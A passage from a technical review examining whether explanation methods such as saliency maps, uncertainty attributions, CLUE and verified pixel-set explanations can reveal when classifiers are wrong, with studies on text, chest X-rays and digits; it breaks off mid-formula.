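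A fairer test would compare the effect of removing top-ranked features with that of removing random features from the same cases. Mikriukov and colleagues instead used randomly selected cases as their comparison group. They also report a second experiment in which explanations with low uncertainty focused more on informative features than on noise.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that scores from tests like this are also sensitive to whether researchers track the model's confidence in the predicted class or in the true class. These are the same class when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, removing an important feature might lower the model's confidence in one and raise it in the other.

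### Are explanations of uncertain predictions less plausible?

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) measured plausibility instead, scoring each explanation by how highly it ranked the words that people had marked as important. They tested five language models and four gradient-based attribution methods on the original texts and on noisy versions with misspellings, synonyms or masked words. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and also by running the model repeatedly with random parts switched off.

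The table shows the range of correlations between uncertainty and plausibility across models, methods and measures. A negative number means explanations of uncertain predictions were less plausible.

| Texts | Original texts | With noisy texts included |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.38 to 0.00 |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Posts labelled for hate speech | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

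Only the film reviews show the expected pattern, and there were just 62 of them. With so few texts, chance could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.25 in either direction. On the other two datasets, each with over a thousand texts, the models' explanations agreed somewhat better with human judgement when the models were less sure.

Marjanović and colleagues suggest that social media posts contain a lot of noise, and that models trained on them get better at finding the important words when uncertain. They also note that some kinds of added noise made the hate-speech models more confident and their explanations less plausible. This would produce a positive correlation between uncertainty and plausibility, but it can't be the main reason for the correlation, which was stronger without added noise.

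An odd-looking explanation is therefore not a reliable sign that a model is unsure. These correlations only include correct predictions, so they can't show whether odd-looking explanations are a sign that the model is wrong.

Another result from the same paper is more encouraging for error detection. Rewriting words in "leetspeak", which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, sharply reduced the accuracy of the language model BERT while barely raising its uncertainty. But three of the four attribution methods gave less stable explanations under leetspeak than under synonym replacement, even with only 5% of the words altered. The explanations were therefore sensitive to a problem that had little effect on the model's confidence. This result compares types of noise, though, averaged over many texts. Catching individual errors would require the stability of explanations to differ between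 right and wrong predictions within the same kind of text.

### Words that lower the confidence

Some researchers try to explain the uncertainty itself. The simplest approach uses the features that an ordinary attribution method scores as negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a film review that a model correctly classifies as positive with 69% confidence. Removing the words "dreadful" and "hard", which count against the prediction, raises the confidence to 93%.

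They call these "uncertain words" and find them in two ways. The first leaves out one word at a time. If $f_{\hat y}(x)$ is the model's confidence in its predicted class $\hat y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$, the word's score is

$$S_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus i})$$

If removing a word raises the confidence from 0.69 to 0.80, for example, the word's score is −0.11. The second method approximates a word's Shapley value by averaging its effect over 200 random subsets of the text.

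Chen, Du and Ji evaluated the methods by removing the five or ten lowest-scoring words from each text, which raised the model's average confidence. This is a weak test because the first method gives a word a negative score when removing it raises the confidence, so the test mostly checks that the effects of single words carry over to groups. The words themselves are more informative. In film reviews, many were typical of the opposite class, such as "great" in a review classified as negative. Others were negations like "not" and "no", which rarely ranked among the words supporting a prediction.

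In a second evaluation, people guessed the model's prediction from the words that supported it, then guessed whether removing the uncertain words would raise the model's confidence. They did better on the second question in 9 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and method. But the method selects words that lower confidence, so someone who always answered "yes" might also do well.

Uncertain words could help a reader find errors, although neither evaluation tested this. Suppose a model classifies "The cast is great but the film is dreadful" as positive with a confidence of 0.6. "Dreadful" would be an uncertain word, and it is also the best evidence that the prediction is wrong. A reader can see this from the word's meaning, but a program that uses only the word's score can't, because "dreadful" also had a negative score in the review that the model classified correctly. If the model had ignored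 "dreadful" and confidently classified the review as positive, the word's score would be near zero and the explanation would not point to it.

### Pixels that raise the entropy

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, explain uncertainty in images by attributing the entropy of the prediction to pixels. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the entropy is

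$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

With two classes, the entropy $H$ of the predicted probabilities is 0.69 when they are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Perez and colleagues apply integrated gradients to $H$ instead of the class score. In a photograph from a set of cats and dogs, the resulting map highlighted a leash and a human hand as sources of uncertainty.

A black baseline image works poorly for attributing a prediction's entropy to pixels. Perez and colleagues instead search for a realistic image that resembles the original, belongs to the class the model predicted for the original, and gives a prediction with almost no entropy. They then follow a path of realistic images from this baseline to the original. They generate these images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other turns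 such a list back into an image. Because the baseline prediction has almost no entropy, the attributions add up to roughly the entropy of the original prediction. That total can be computed without the attributions, so only their locations can add new information, as with attributions of a class score.

In a two-class model, even the locations may add little. Let $z$ be the logit and $p$ the probability of the first class. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $p$ is $\log((1-p)/p) = -z$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, so

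$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i} = -z\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so a gradient map of the entropy is a gradient map of the logit with a different strength and, if $z$ is positive, the opposite sign. When $z = 0$, the map is blank, although the model is as uncertain as it can be. Integrated gradients combine many such maps along a path, so the result can differ from an ordinary attribution. The two can also differ more when there are three or more classes, or when several models disagree.

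Perez and colleagues tested their maps by blurring the pixels that contributed most to the entropy. For a model recognising smiles in photographs of faces, blurring about 5% of the image's information removed 32% of the entropy. The same test removed 18% with ordinary integrated gradients and the same kind of baseline, and 1% with LIME. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, ordinary integrated gradients with this baseline did slightly better than the new method. All the results depend on the strength of the blur, and the published figures use the most favourable setting.

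The test needs no correct labels, so a method can do well on it without helping anyone find errors. For example, if the model mistakes a 4 for a 9, the baseline is a clear 9, and the map shows how the image differs from that baseline, such as the gap at the top of the 4. Blurring that gap lowers the entropy by making the model more confident in its mistake. A person might recognise the gap as evidence for a 4, but would probably have recognised the digit anyway.

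### Changing an input until the model is sure

Antorán and colleagues developed Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE) to show what would have to change in an input for the model to be sure. CLUE looks for an input close to the original but with low uncertainty. They designed it for Bayesian neural networks, which can estimate epistemic uncertainty because they average over many possible settings of their weights.

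Changing the pixels directly tends to produce meaningless noise that happens to make the model confident. CLUE instead changes the compressed representation $z$ in a variational autoencoder. The decoder $\mu$ turns $z$ into an input, and the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}(y \mid \mu(z)) + d(\mu(z), x_0)$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about the new input, and the second is its distance from the original input $x_0$. The search starts from the compressed version of $x_0$ and adjusts $z$ in up to 35 small steps. The explanation is the difference between the result and the original, such as a few strokes that would turn an ambiguous digit into a clear one.

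The same uncertain input can have more than one explanation. In the main experiments, the objective did not tie the new input to the original prediction, so an ambiguous digit could become either a clear 4 or a clear 9. *δ-CLUE* (2021) extends the method to return a varied set of such changes. The autoencoder can also distort the explanation. When Antorán and colleagues used one with too little capacity, compressing and rebuilding an uncertain digit was enough to make the model more confident. The highlighted differences then included details that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce but that were unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

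To test CLUE, Antorán and colleagues built artificial datasets with known true probabilities, so they could check whether changing an input removed real ambiguity or only lowered the network's estimate of its uncertainty. They also compared CLUE with two simpler methods on five datasets and both types of uncertainty, scoring each method by how much uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input. CLUE was best or tied for best in five of the ten comparisons, including both on handwritten digits, the dataset with the most features.

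The paper also reports a study with graduate students in machine learning, ten for each version of the survey. Participants saw one case on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then predicted whether the model would be certain on a third. Their accuracy was 82% when CLUE generated the certain case, 62% when another person chose it, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when a simple gradient step produced it.

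The students had learned something about when the model is unsure, but they were not asked when it is wrong. Antorán and colleagues applied CLUE only to the roughly 20% of test cases with the highest uncertainty. They assumed the system would decline to decide these cases, which would then go to a human. CLUE could show that person which features to check, or show a developer which groups of people need more training data. They did not intend it to find errors among the other 80%.

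### Guaranteeing a minimum confidence

An abductive explanation is a logic-based explanation that gives a minimal set of feature values guaranteeing the model's prediction, whatever the values of the other features. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) points out that these values don't guarantee the model's confidence. In one of its examples, a model assigns a person to a class with 0.98 confidence, and five feature values are enough to guarantee that class. But another person with the same five values could get the same prediction with only 0.51 confidence.

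They define the minimum confidence threshold of an explanation $E$ as the least confident score among all inputs $x'$ that match it. For a prediction of the positive class, this is

$$\mathrm{MCT}(E) = \min_{x' \supseteq E} S(x')$$

where $S$ is the model's log-odds. For the negative class, it is the maximum. The user chooses a required score $\tau$, and the algorithm starts with all the feature values of the case. It tries to drop them one at a time, each time computing the worst score that the remaining values allow. If that score still meets the requirement, the feature goes. If not, it stays.

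In the example above, Chagas and colleagues required half of the original log-odds, equivalent to a confidence of about 0.88, and the algorithm found a six-feature explanation that guaranteed 0.89. They repeated this on four datasets, using 100 cases per class from each. For emails predicted positive in a spam dataset, the average confidence was 0.92, but ordinary abductive explanations guaranteed an average of only 0.52. Requiring three quarters of the original log-odds raised the guaranteed average to 0.89 and the average number of features from 13 to 19 out of 57.

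Unlike attributions, these guarantees are exact. However, the worst case may be unrealistic, because the search considers every combination of values for the remaining features, including ones that never occur in practice. A low guarantee therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsure about any real case.

The guarantee also can't exceed the confidence of the case it explains, since that case matches its own explanation. A prediction with confidence 0.55 can have a guarantee of at most 0.55. For a wrong prediction with confidence 0.98, the algorithm can return a short explanation with a strong guarantee, just as it can for a correct one. That guarantee would prove that the model is confident about every case that matches the explanation, but the model may be wrong about many of those cases if it has learned a false rule.

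## Do attributions for wrong predictions look different from those for right ones?

The most direct test is to sort a model's predictions into right and wrong and compare their explanations. A difference should be easiest to see when a misleading feature sits in a known place, because a heatmap should highlight that place whenever the feature misleads the model. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with such a feature, then tried the same comparison on chest X-rays.

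### A shortcut in the corner

Their artificial images contain one or two crosses, and the model classifies each image by the number of crosses. Each image also has a small box in a bottom corner. In the 500 training images, the box is on the left if there is one cross and on the right if there are two, so a model can classify them correctly using only the box. The test images swap the corners, so a model that relies only on the box gets every one wrong.

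ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, learned the shortcut. Its AUC on images with swapped corners was 0. This AUC works like error AUROC but compares images from the two classes instead of right and wrong predictions, so 0 means that the classifier ranked every pair of images, one from each class, in the wrong order.

Viviano and colleagues then used masks showing where the crosses were to steer the training. The simplest method shuffles the pixels outside the mask, which destroys the box. Another, ActDiff, compares the network's internal representation $o$ of the full image with that of the shuffled one, and adds the difference to the usual classification loss:

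$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

A network that reacts to the box represents the two versions differently and is penalised for it. An adversarial method with a similar aim trains a second network to predict which version the first one received, and trains the first so that the second cannot. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons work on the attribution directly, by penalising gradients outside the mask.

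All five methods stopped the network from relying on the box, but the two gradient penalties made training unstable and never reached the best accuracy. Across training runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also classified better. The average map for correct predictions looked clearly different from the average map for wrong ones. However, the network trained on shuffled backgrounds classified well even though its maps still highlighted the box.

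### The same comparison on chest X-rays

For the first X-ray task, detecting an enlarged heart, Viviano and colleagues combined images from two hospital collections. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. The test data reversed the proportions. The second task was detecting pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

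The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the masks for the pneumonia task were boxes that experts drew around the pneumonia. The table shows how well each network classified the reversed test data and how much its integrated-gradients maps overlapped with the masks. Overlap is the area that the map and mask share divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match.

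| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Better maps no longer came with better classification. ActDiff produced the best pneumonia classifier and the worst maps. GradMask slightly improved the maps but left the classifier no better than chance.

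The maps responded somewhat to the shortcut. When Viviano and colleagues trained ordinary networks on data without the shortcut, AUC rose to 0.93 for hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia, and overlap rose to 0.42 for hearts and 0.10 for pneumonia. The averaged maps of the networks with the shortcut put more weight on the shoulders. Someone comparing both networks might have noticed the problem, but an auditor usually has only one network.

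Within a single network, the average maps for correct and wrong predictions showed no obvious difference on either task, with or without the shortcut. But the comparison was only visual, and averaging can hide differences between individual maps. The box in the artificial images remained visible after averaging because it always appeared in a corner. If one wrong prediction relied on the left shoulder and another on the abdomen, the average would be a blur. The result is therefore evidence against wrong predictions relying on one typical part of the image, but individual maps might still contain a clue that a prediction is wrong.

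The shortcut may also not be confined to one region. X-rays from two hospitals can differ in brightness or contrast across the whole image, including the heart and lungs. A network that relies on such a difference can be wrong even when its heatmap covers exactly the right organ. Viviano and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation may not always come from a particular region. They now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose an overfitted model, but caution that they tested small medical datasets with large differences between training and test data.

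### Heatmaps that miss the disease

A misplaced heatmap is a useful warning only if heatmaps are usually in the right place. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared heatmaps from eight methods with experts' markings of collapsed lungs and pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the hottest pixels fall inside the marked region and cover most of it.

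For comparison, the researchers averaged all the markings in the training and validation data into a single mask and used it for every patient. This mask does not depend on the patient's X-ray, yet on pneumonia it scored 0.47 and beat seven of the eight methods. On collapsed lungs it scored 0.14, significantly better than four methods and not significantly different from three, including Grad-CAM. A heatmap in a plausible place may therefore reflect little more than where the disease usually occurs.

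The exception was XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of separate pixels. It scored 0.52 on pneumonia and 0.22 on collapsed lungs. XRAI agreed best with the experts, but it was not especially sensitive to what the network had learned. Its maps changed too little to pass the test with randomised weights.

Maps also changed when Arun and colleagues trained the same type of network again from a different random starting point. For collapsed lungs, only two of the eight methods had an average similarity above 0.5 between the two networks' maps, where 1 means identical. If both networks classify about equally well, much of the variation in their maps is unrelated to whether a prediction is right.

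Some evidence suggests that heatmaps are better placed when the model is more confident. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Grad-CAM maps overlapped with these outlines 24% less on average than a second group of radiologists' outlines did. The maps' overlap rose with the model's predicted probability for all ten findings, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over all 2,365 cases.

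Part of that correlation is built into the calculation, which blanks the heatmap if the predicted probability is below a cut-off. A missed finding therefore has both a low probability and an overlap of zero. A false positive also gets zero, however sensible its heatmap looks, because the radiologists outlined nothing. Among correctly detected findings, the hottest pixel fell inside the outline more often at higher probabilities for only four of the ten types of finding. Large abnormalities also had better-placed heatmaps, and if they are also easier to detect, size could explain some of the remaining link.

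Overlap with an expert's outline can't be used to detect failures, because the outline already contains the answer. A detector has to use something available without the outline, such as how concentrated the heatmap is. Chapagai and colleagues tested that measure at a new hospital.

### Scattered attention in brain scans

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained two types of network to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and a class without a tumour. On confident, correct predictions, the heatmaps focused on the tumour. When a network was wrong, the highlighted areas tended to be scattered across the image or away from the tumour, a difference that an error detector could use.

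Sharma doesn't report how many errors showed this pattern and gives no measure of scatter. The paper's only heatmaps are eight examples, one per class for each network, all for confident, correct predictions. According to the caption, the maps are qualitative aids that support no quantitative claim. The reported accuracy of about 96% on 1,112 test images implies roughly 40 errors per trained network, but it is unclear from the paper how many of the heatmaps for those errors Sharma inspected.

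Even if the pattern is real, hand-picked examples can make it look much more useful than it is. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 40 of them wrong, and the heatmaps are scattered for 60% of the wrong predictions and 30% of the right ones. That gives 24 wrong predictions with scattered maps and 672 right ones with focused maps. An author could fill a page with examples from these two groups without showing an exception. But 288 right predictions also have scattered maps, so a reader who distrusts every prediction with a scattered map would be correct only 24 times out of 312.

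Sharma also notes that the scattered maps came from predictions with high entropy, which the system already sends to a radiologist. Setting aside the most uncertain 5% of scans raised accuracy on the rest to about 98%. That leaves around 21 errors among the roughly 1,056 remaining scans, about half the original number. Scattered attention would be most useful if it also appeared on these remaining errors.

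### How many pixels a guarantee needs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, did measure the difference between right and wrong predictions. Their explanations resemble the abductive ones in which a set of feature values guarantees the prediction, but the other features can vary only slightly. If $A$ is the set of pixels in the explanation and $B$ contains all the others, the guarantee for a classifier $f$ is

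$$\lVert x_B - x'_B \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x_A, x'_B) = f(x)$$

For handwritten digits, $\varepsilon$ was 5%, so the pixels in $B$ could each become up to 5% lighter or darker without changing the predicted digit. The explanation is minimal, meaning that the guarantee would fail if any pixel in $A$ could vary as well.

To find such a set, the algorithm first estimates how much a small change in each pixel could weaken the prediction. It then tries to move pixels into $B$ in batches, starting with the least influential. For each batch, a program called a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change to the pixels in $B$ would change the predicted class. If the proof succeeds, the pixels stay in $B$. If it fails, the algorithm tries smaller batches, and any single pixel that still prevents a proof goes into the explanation. The size of the explanation is the number of pixels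 left in $A$. Testing the pixels in a different order could give a different size, because the algorithm doesn't search for the smallest possible set.

Wu and colleagues compared right and wrong predictions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. They also tested digits they had subtly manipulated to fool a network, as well as a second network trained to resist such manipulation. The table gives the average number of pixels per explanation.

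| Network | Digits | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 177 | 399 |
| Ordinary | Manipulated | 466 | 562 |
| Trained to resist manipulation | Original | 128 | 311 |
| Trained to resist manipulation | Manipulated | 299 | 536 |

Wrong predictions had larger explanations than correct ones in every row. The averages understate the gap because they leave out predictions for which all the pixels could vary at once. For the resistant network on original digits, these made up 52% of correct predictions but only 2% of wrong ones. No single threshold works everywhere, though, because the ordinary network's correct predictions on manipulated digits had larger explanations than its wrong predictions on original ones.

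Wu and colleagues tested whether explanation size can detect errors, using 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions from each of two datasets, MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic-sign photographs. On both, they describe the AUROC of explanation size for detecting errors as competitive with that of the model's highest softmax probability. They then trained a simple classifier on size and confidence together, which told right predictions from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs. They report no such classifier using confidence alone, so it is unclear how much size contributed.

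The 82% accuracy also overstates how useful the detector would be in practice, because it was tested on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The ordinary digit network was 94% accurate, so 1,000 of its predictions would include about 62 errors. If the detector were right 82% of the time on both right and wrong predictions, it would catch 51 of the errors and wrongly flag 169 correct predictions.

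There is a simple reason to expect size and confidence to overlap. Suppose the predicted class leads the runner-up by $m$ logits in a linear model, and changing pixel $i$ by $\varepsilon$ can reduce this lead by at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The pixels in $B$ can then vary together as long as

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i \in B}|w_i| < m$$

When ten pixels can each reduce the lead by 0.5, a lead of 4.2 lets eight vary without changing the prediction, so the explanation contains the other two. With a lead of 1.2, only two can vary and the explanation contains eight. With two classes, the lead $m$ also determines the softmax confidence, so explanation size is just a coarser measure of confidence here. In a neural network, each pixel's effect also depends on the image, so size could add information that confidence doesn't provide.

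Handwritten digits suit this method well because their plain backgrounds leave a network few shortcuts to use. Many errors therefore probably involve badly written digits near the boundary between two classes. Small changes can flip these predictions, which makes their explanations large. A husky mistaken for a wolf because of the snow behind it might be far from the boundary and so have a small explanation.

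The proofs also become slow as networks grow. Each explanation took about 28 seconds for the ordinary digit network, which had two hidden layers of ten units, and about six minutes for a small convolutional network for 32 × 32 colour photographs. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to transformers, including one that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images.

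### Minimal pixel sets for photographs

The difference in size is much smaller on ordinary photographs. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They looked for a small set of pixels that was enough for the model to give its original answer when a uniform value replaced the rest of the image. Wu and colleagues' measure instead keeps the other pixels and changes them only slightly. The pixels Kelly and colleagues found are not guaranteed to produce the same answer on other backgrounds.

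In all 15 models, the average pixel set was larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones. This is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each model made only about 50 to 100 errors on the 500 labelled photographs. But the average difference was only about 2.5% of the image area. For one vision transformer, the sets covered 10.2% of the image for correct predictions and 11.3% for wrong ones. Set size varied far more between models. Correct predictions by the three Inception networks needed 22% to 25% of the image, while wrong predictions by the largest EVA transformer needed only 6.5%.

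How well such a difference can separate individual predictions depends on how much the sizes vary within each group. If the sizes in both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the averages differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\text{error AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference of 2.5 percentage points, a standard deviation of 2 points would give an error AUROC of 0.81. A standard deviation of 10 points would give 0.57, which is little better than guessing.

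## Do explanations detect errors that the model's confidence misses?

Explanations of wrong predictions can differ from those of right ones and still not help a hospital that already ranks its cases by confidence. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues measured the gain over confidence in detecting errors on chest X-rays. They also tested whether a detector fitted at one hospital still worked at others.

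### Three sites and 303,768 decisions

Two classifiers, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, were trained on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. Both were tested on 12 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung, in 21,834 X-rays of other NIH patients, on 8 findings in 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and on 12 findings in 3,000 X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. Checking one X-ray for one finding counts as one decision, so each model made 303,768 decisions.

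A model flags a finding when the probability it assigns exceeds a threshold tuned on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and site. The thresholds also transferred badly to other sites. At Stanford, DenseNet caught less than 1% of edema (fluid in the lungs) cases, compared with 42% at the NIH, although it still ranked X-rays by likelihood of edema fairly well. Since each model made a different mix of errors at each site, a warning about individual cases would have been valuable.

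The baseline detector used two measures of confidence. One was the margin between the model's log-odds and the threshold. The other was how much the probability changed when the X-ray was flipped left to right. The explanation score was "anatomical enrichment", which measures how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest. If $L(u)$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $u$, $R$ is the chest region and $\Omega$ is the whole image, then

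$$E = \frac{\sum_{u \in R} L(u) \,/ \sum_{u \in \Omega} L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

If the chest fills 55% of the image and contains 88% of the attribution, the enrichment is 0.88/0.55 = 1.6. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 1, and one entirely inside the chest would score 1.82. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

Chapagai and colleagues set out three hypotheses before the analysis:

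- Heatmaps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Heatmaps for wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than those for right flags.
- Adding enrichment to confidence improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

### Wrong flags looked as plausible as right ones

The first hypothesis held for DenseNet but not for ViT. DenseNet's heatmaps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. ViT's heatmaps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. Heatmaps can therefore change when the images come from a different hospital, but the change doesn't show whether the model has become less reliable.

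To test the third hypothesis, Chapagai and colleagues fitted two logistic regressions to half of the NIH test patients. If $m$ is the margin, $g$ is the change after flipping and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the detectors were

$$s_1 = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1|m| + \beta_2 g)$$

$$s_2 = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1|m| + \gamma_2 g + \gamma_3 E)$$

They then compared the detectors on the other half of the NIH patients and at the new hospitals. The table gives the error AUROC for flags using Grad-CAM heatmaps.

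| Model and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Both confidence measures | Enrichment added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.000 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
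| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

Enrichment alone was close to chance except for DenseNet in Hanoi, so the second hypothesis mostly failed. The third failed for both models at every site, where the 95% confidence intervals ruled out any gain above 0.0104.

The margin was useful, though far from perfect. Keeping only the half of DenseNet's Hanoi flags with the largest margins reduced the share of wrong flags from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced that share to 50%. At the NIH, selecting flags by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping them all.

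The failure doesn't seem specific to Grad-CAM. Chapagai and colleagues also computed LIME and SHAP attributions for flags on up to 500 X-rays per site. With ViT, enrichment based on these methods had an error AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54 at every site.

For flags, enrichment was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so it added new information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right. Although a class activation map adds up to the class score, enrichment depends on where the evidence is.

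### The relation reversed between hospitals

The largest change in the table is a loss, for DenseNet in Hanoi. The detector had learned its weights at the NIH, where flags with concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong than other flags with similar confidence. It therefore gave enrichment a small negative weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, this weight penalised flags with concentrated heatmaps even though they were more often right.

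Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal came from the mix of findings. In a simplified example, heatmaps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.9, and heatmaps for hazy patches in the lungs always have 1.4. Each hospital has 100 flags for each finding. Within each finding, enrichment never varies, so it can't separate right flags from wrong ones.

| | Heart flags that are right | Lung flags that are right | Error AUROC of enrichment |
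|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 30% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Second hospital | 70% | 20% | 0.75 |

Enrichment appears informative at both hospitals, in opposite directions, but it only shows which finding the model flagged. A detector could learn without a heatmap how reliable each kind of flag is.

The real data resemble this example. When the researchers looked at one finding at a time, DenseNet's enrichment had a median error AUROC of 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Enrichment detected errors better than chance in only 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, while the margin did so in 14.

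When the researchers refitted the detectors on labelled cases from the new hospital in Hanoi, the weight on enrichment changed to the correct, positive sign, at 0.348. But the gain on held-out cases was 0.009, with a confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.024, so it may well be zero.

Confidence measures can have the same problem. Any weight learned at one hospital can make error detection worse at another. In Hanoi, combining DenseNet's margin with the flipping test lowered the error AUROC from 0.685 to 0.669.

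### Missed findings were different

A model can also fail by missing a disease. DenseNet's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for correct negatives, so higher enrichment was a sign of error. The error AUROC was 0.35 at the NIH, 0.30 at Stanford and 0.22 in Hanoi. Reversing the score would turn these into 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78.

Many missed findings are near misses, where the model detected evidence of disease in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin identified these near misses better than enrichment did, with an error AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 for DenseNet. Adding enrichment to the margin, using the NIH weights, therefore improved detection of missed findings by at most 0.002 for DenseNet and 0.008 for ViT.

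Refitting on local cases did help here, with gains of 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT at Stanford, and 0.024 for DenseNet in Hanoi. The largest gain came where confidence was weakest. ViT's margin had an error AUROC of only 0.585 for missed findings at Stanford. This is the best evidence in the study that heatmaps can add information beyond confidence. However, Chapagai and colleagues added the refitted analyses after the planned ones and describe them as exploratory. They also think a hospital with labelled cases would do better to use those cases to adjust its thresholds and confidence scores.

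### How far the X-ray result extends

Enrichment would give the same score to a heatmap on the diseased lung and one on the healthy lung, if both were entirely inside the chest. Nearly all of DenseNet's heatmaps were also concentrated on the chest, with fewer than 3% of flags scoring below 1, so there were few obviously misplaced ones to catch. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of summarising heatmaps, such as measuring the disagreement between explanation methods, might behave differently. Their own methods did disagree on DenseNet, where the enrichment scores from LIME correlated only weakly with those from Grad-CAM and SHAP.

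The study did not test attribution methods designed for transformers, and Grad-CAM worked poorly on ViT. The NIH labels were automated, and their mistakes could hide a real difference between the heatmaps of right and wrong flags. Radiologists agreed on the labels at Stanford and in Hanoi. Some findings were also rare, with only 10 lung lesions and 16 collapsed lungs in the Stanford data. No radiologists took part as readers, so the study doesn't show how a person would have interpreted the heatmaps.

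### A calibrator that learns from word types

The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from work on text. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) study the case where a user can query a language model but can't retrain it, and wants to use it on material unfamiliar to the model. They train a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether each of the first model's answers is right.

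The main task was answering questions about a passage by picking out a span of its words. The researchers trained the language model RoBERTa on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles, then tested it on three other datasets. HotpotQA questions often require several steps of reasoning, and TriviaQA uses passages from the web. SQuAD-Adv adds a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage. For the question "In which city was Marie Curie born?", it might add "Clara Dorn was born in the city of Lisbon." A model that answers "Lisbon" has picked a sentence that matches most of the question but has the wrong name.

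An attribution could reveal this by giving "Marie" and "Curie" low scores. The calibrator can't learn a separate rule for every name, so Ye and Durrett add up the attributions by type of word. If $\phi_i$ is the LIME or SHAP score of word $i$, and $V(x_i)$ is the set of properties of that word, the feature for property $v$ is

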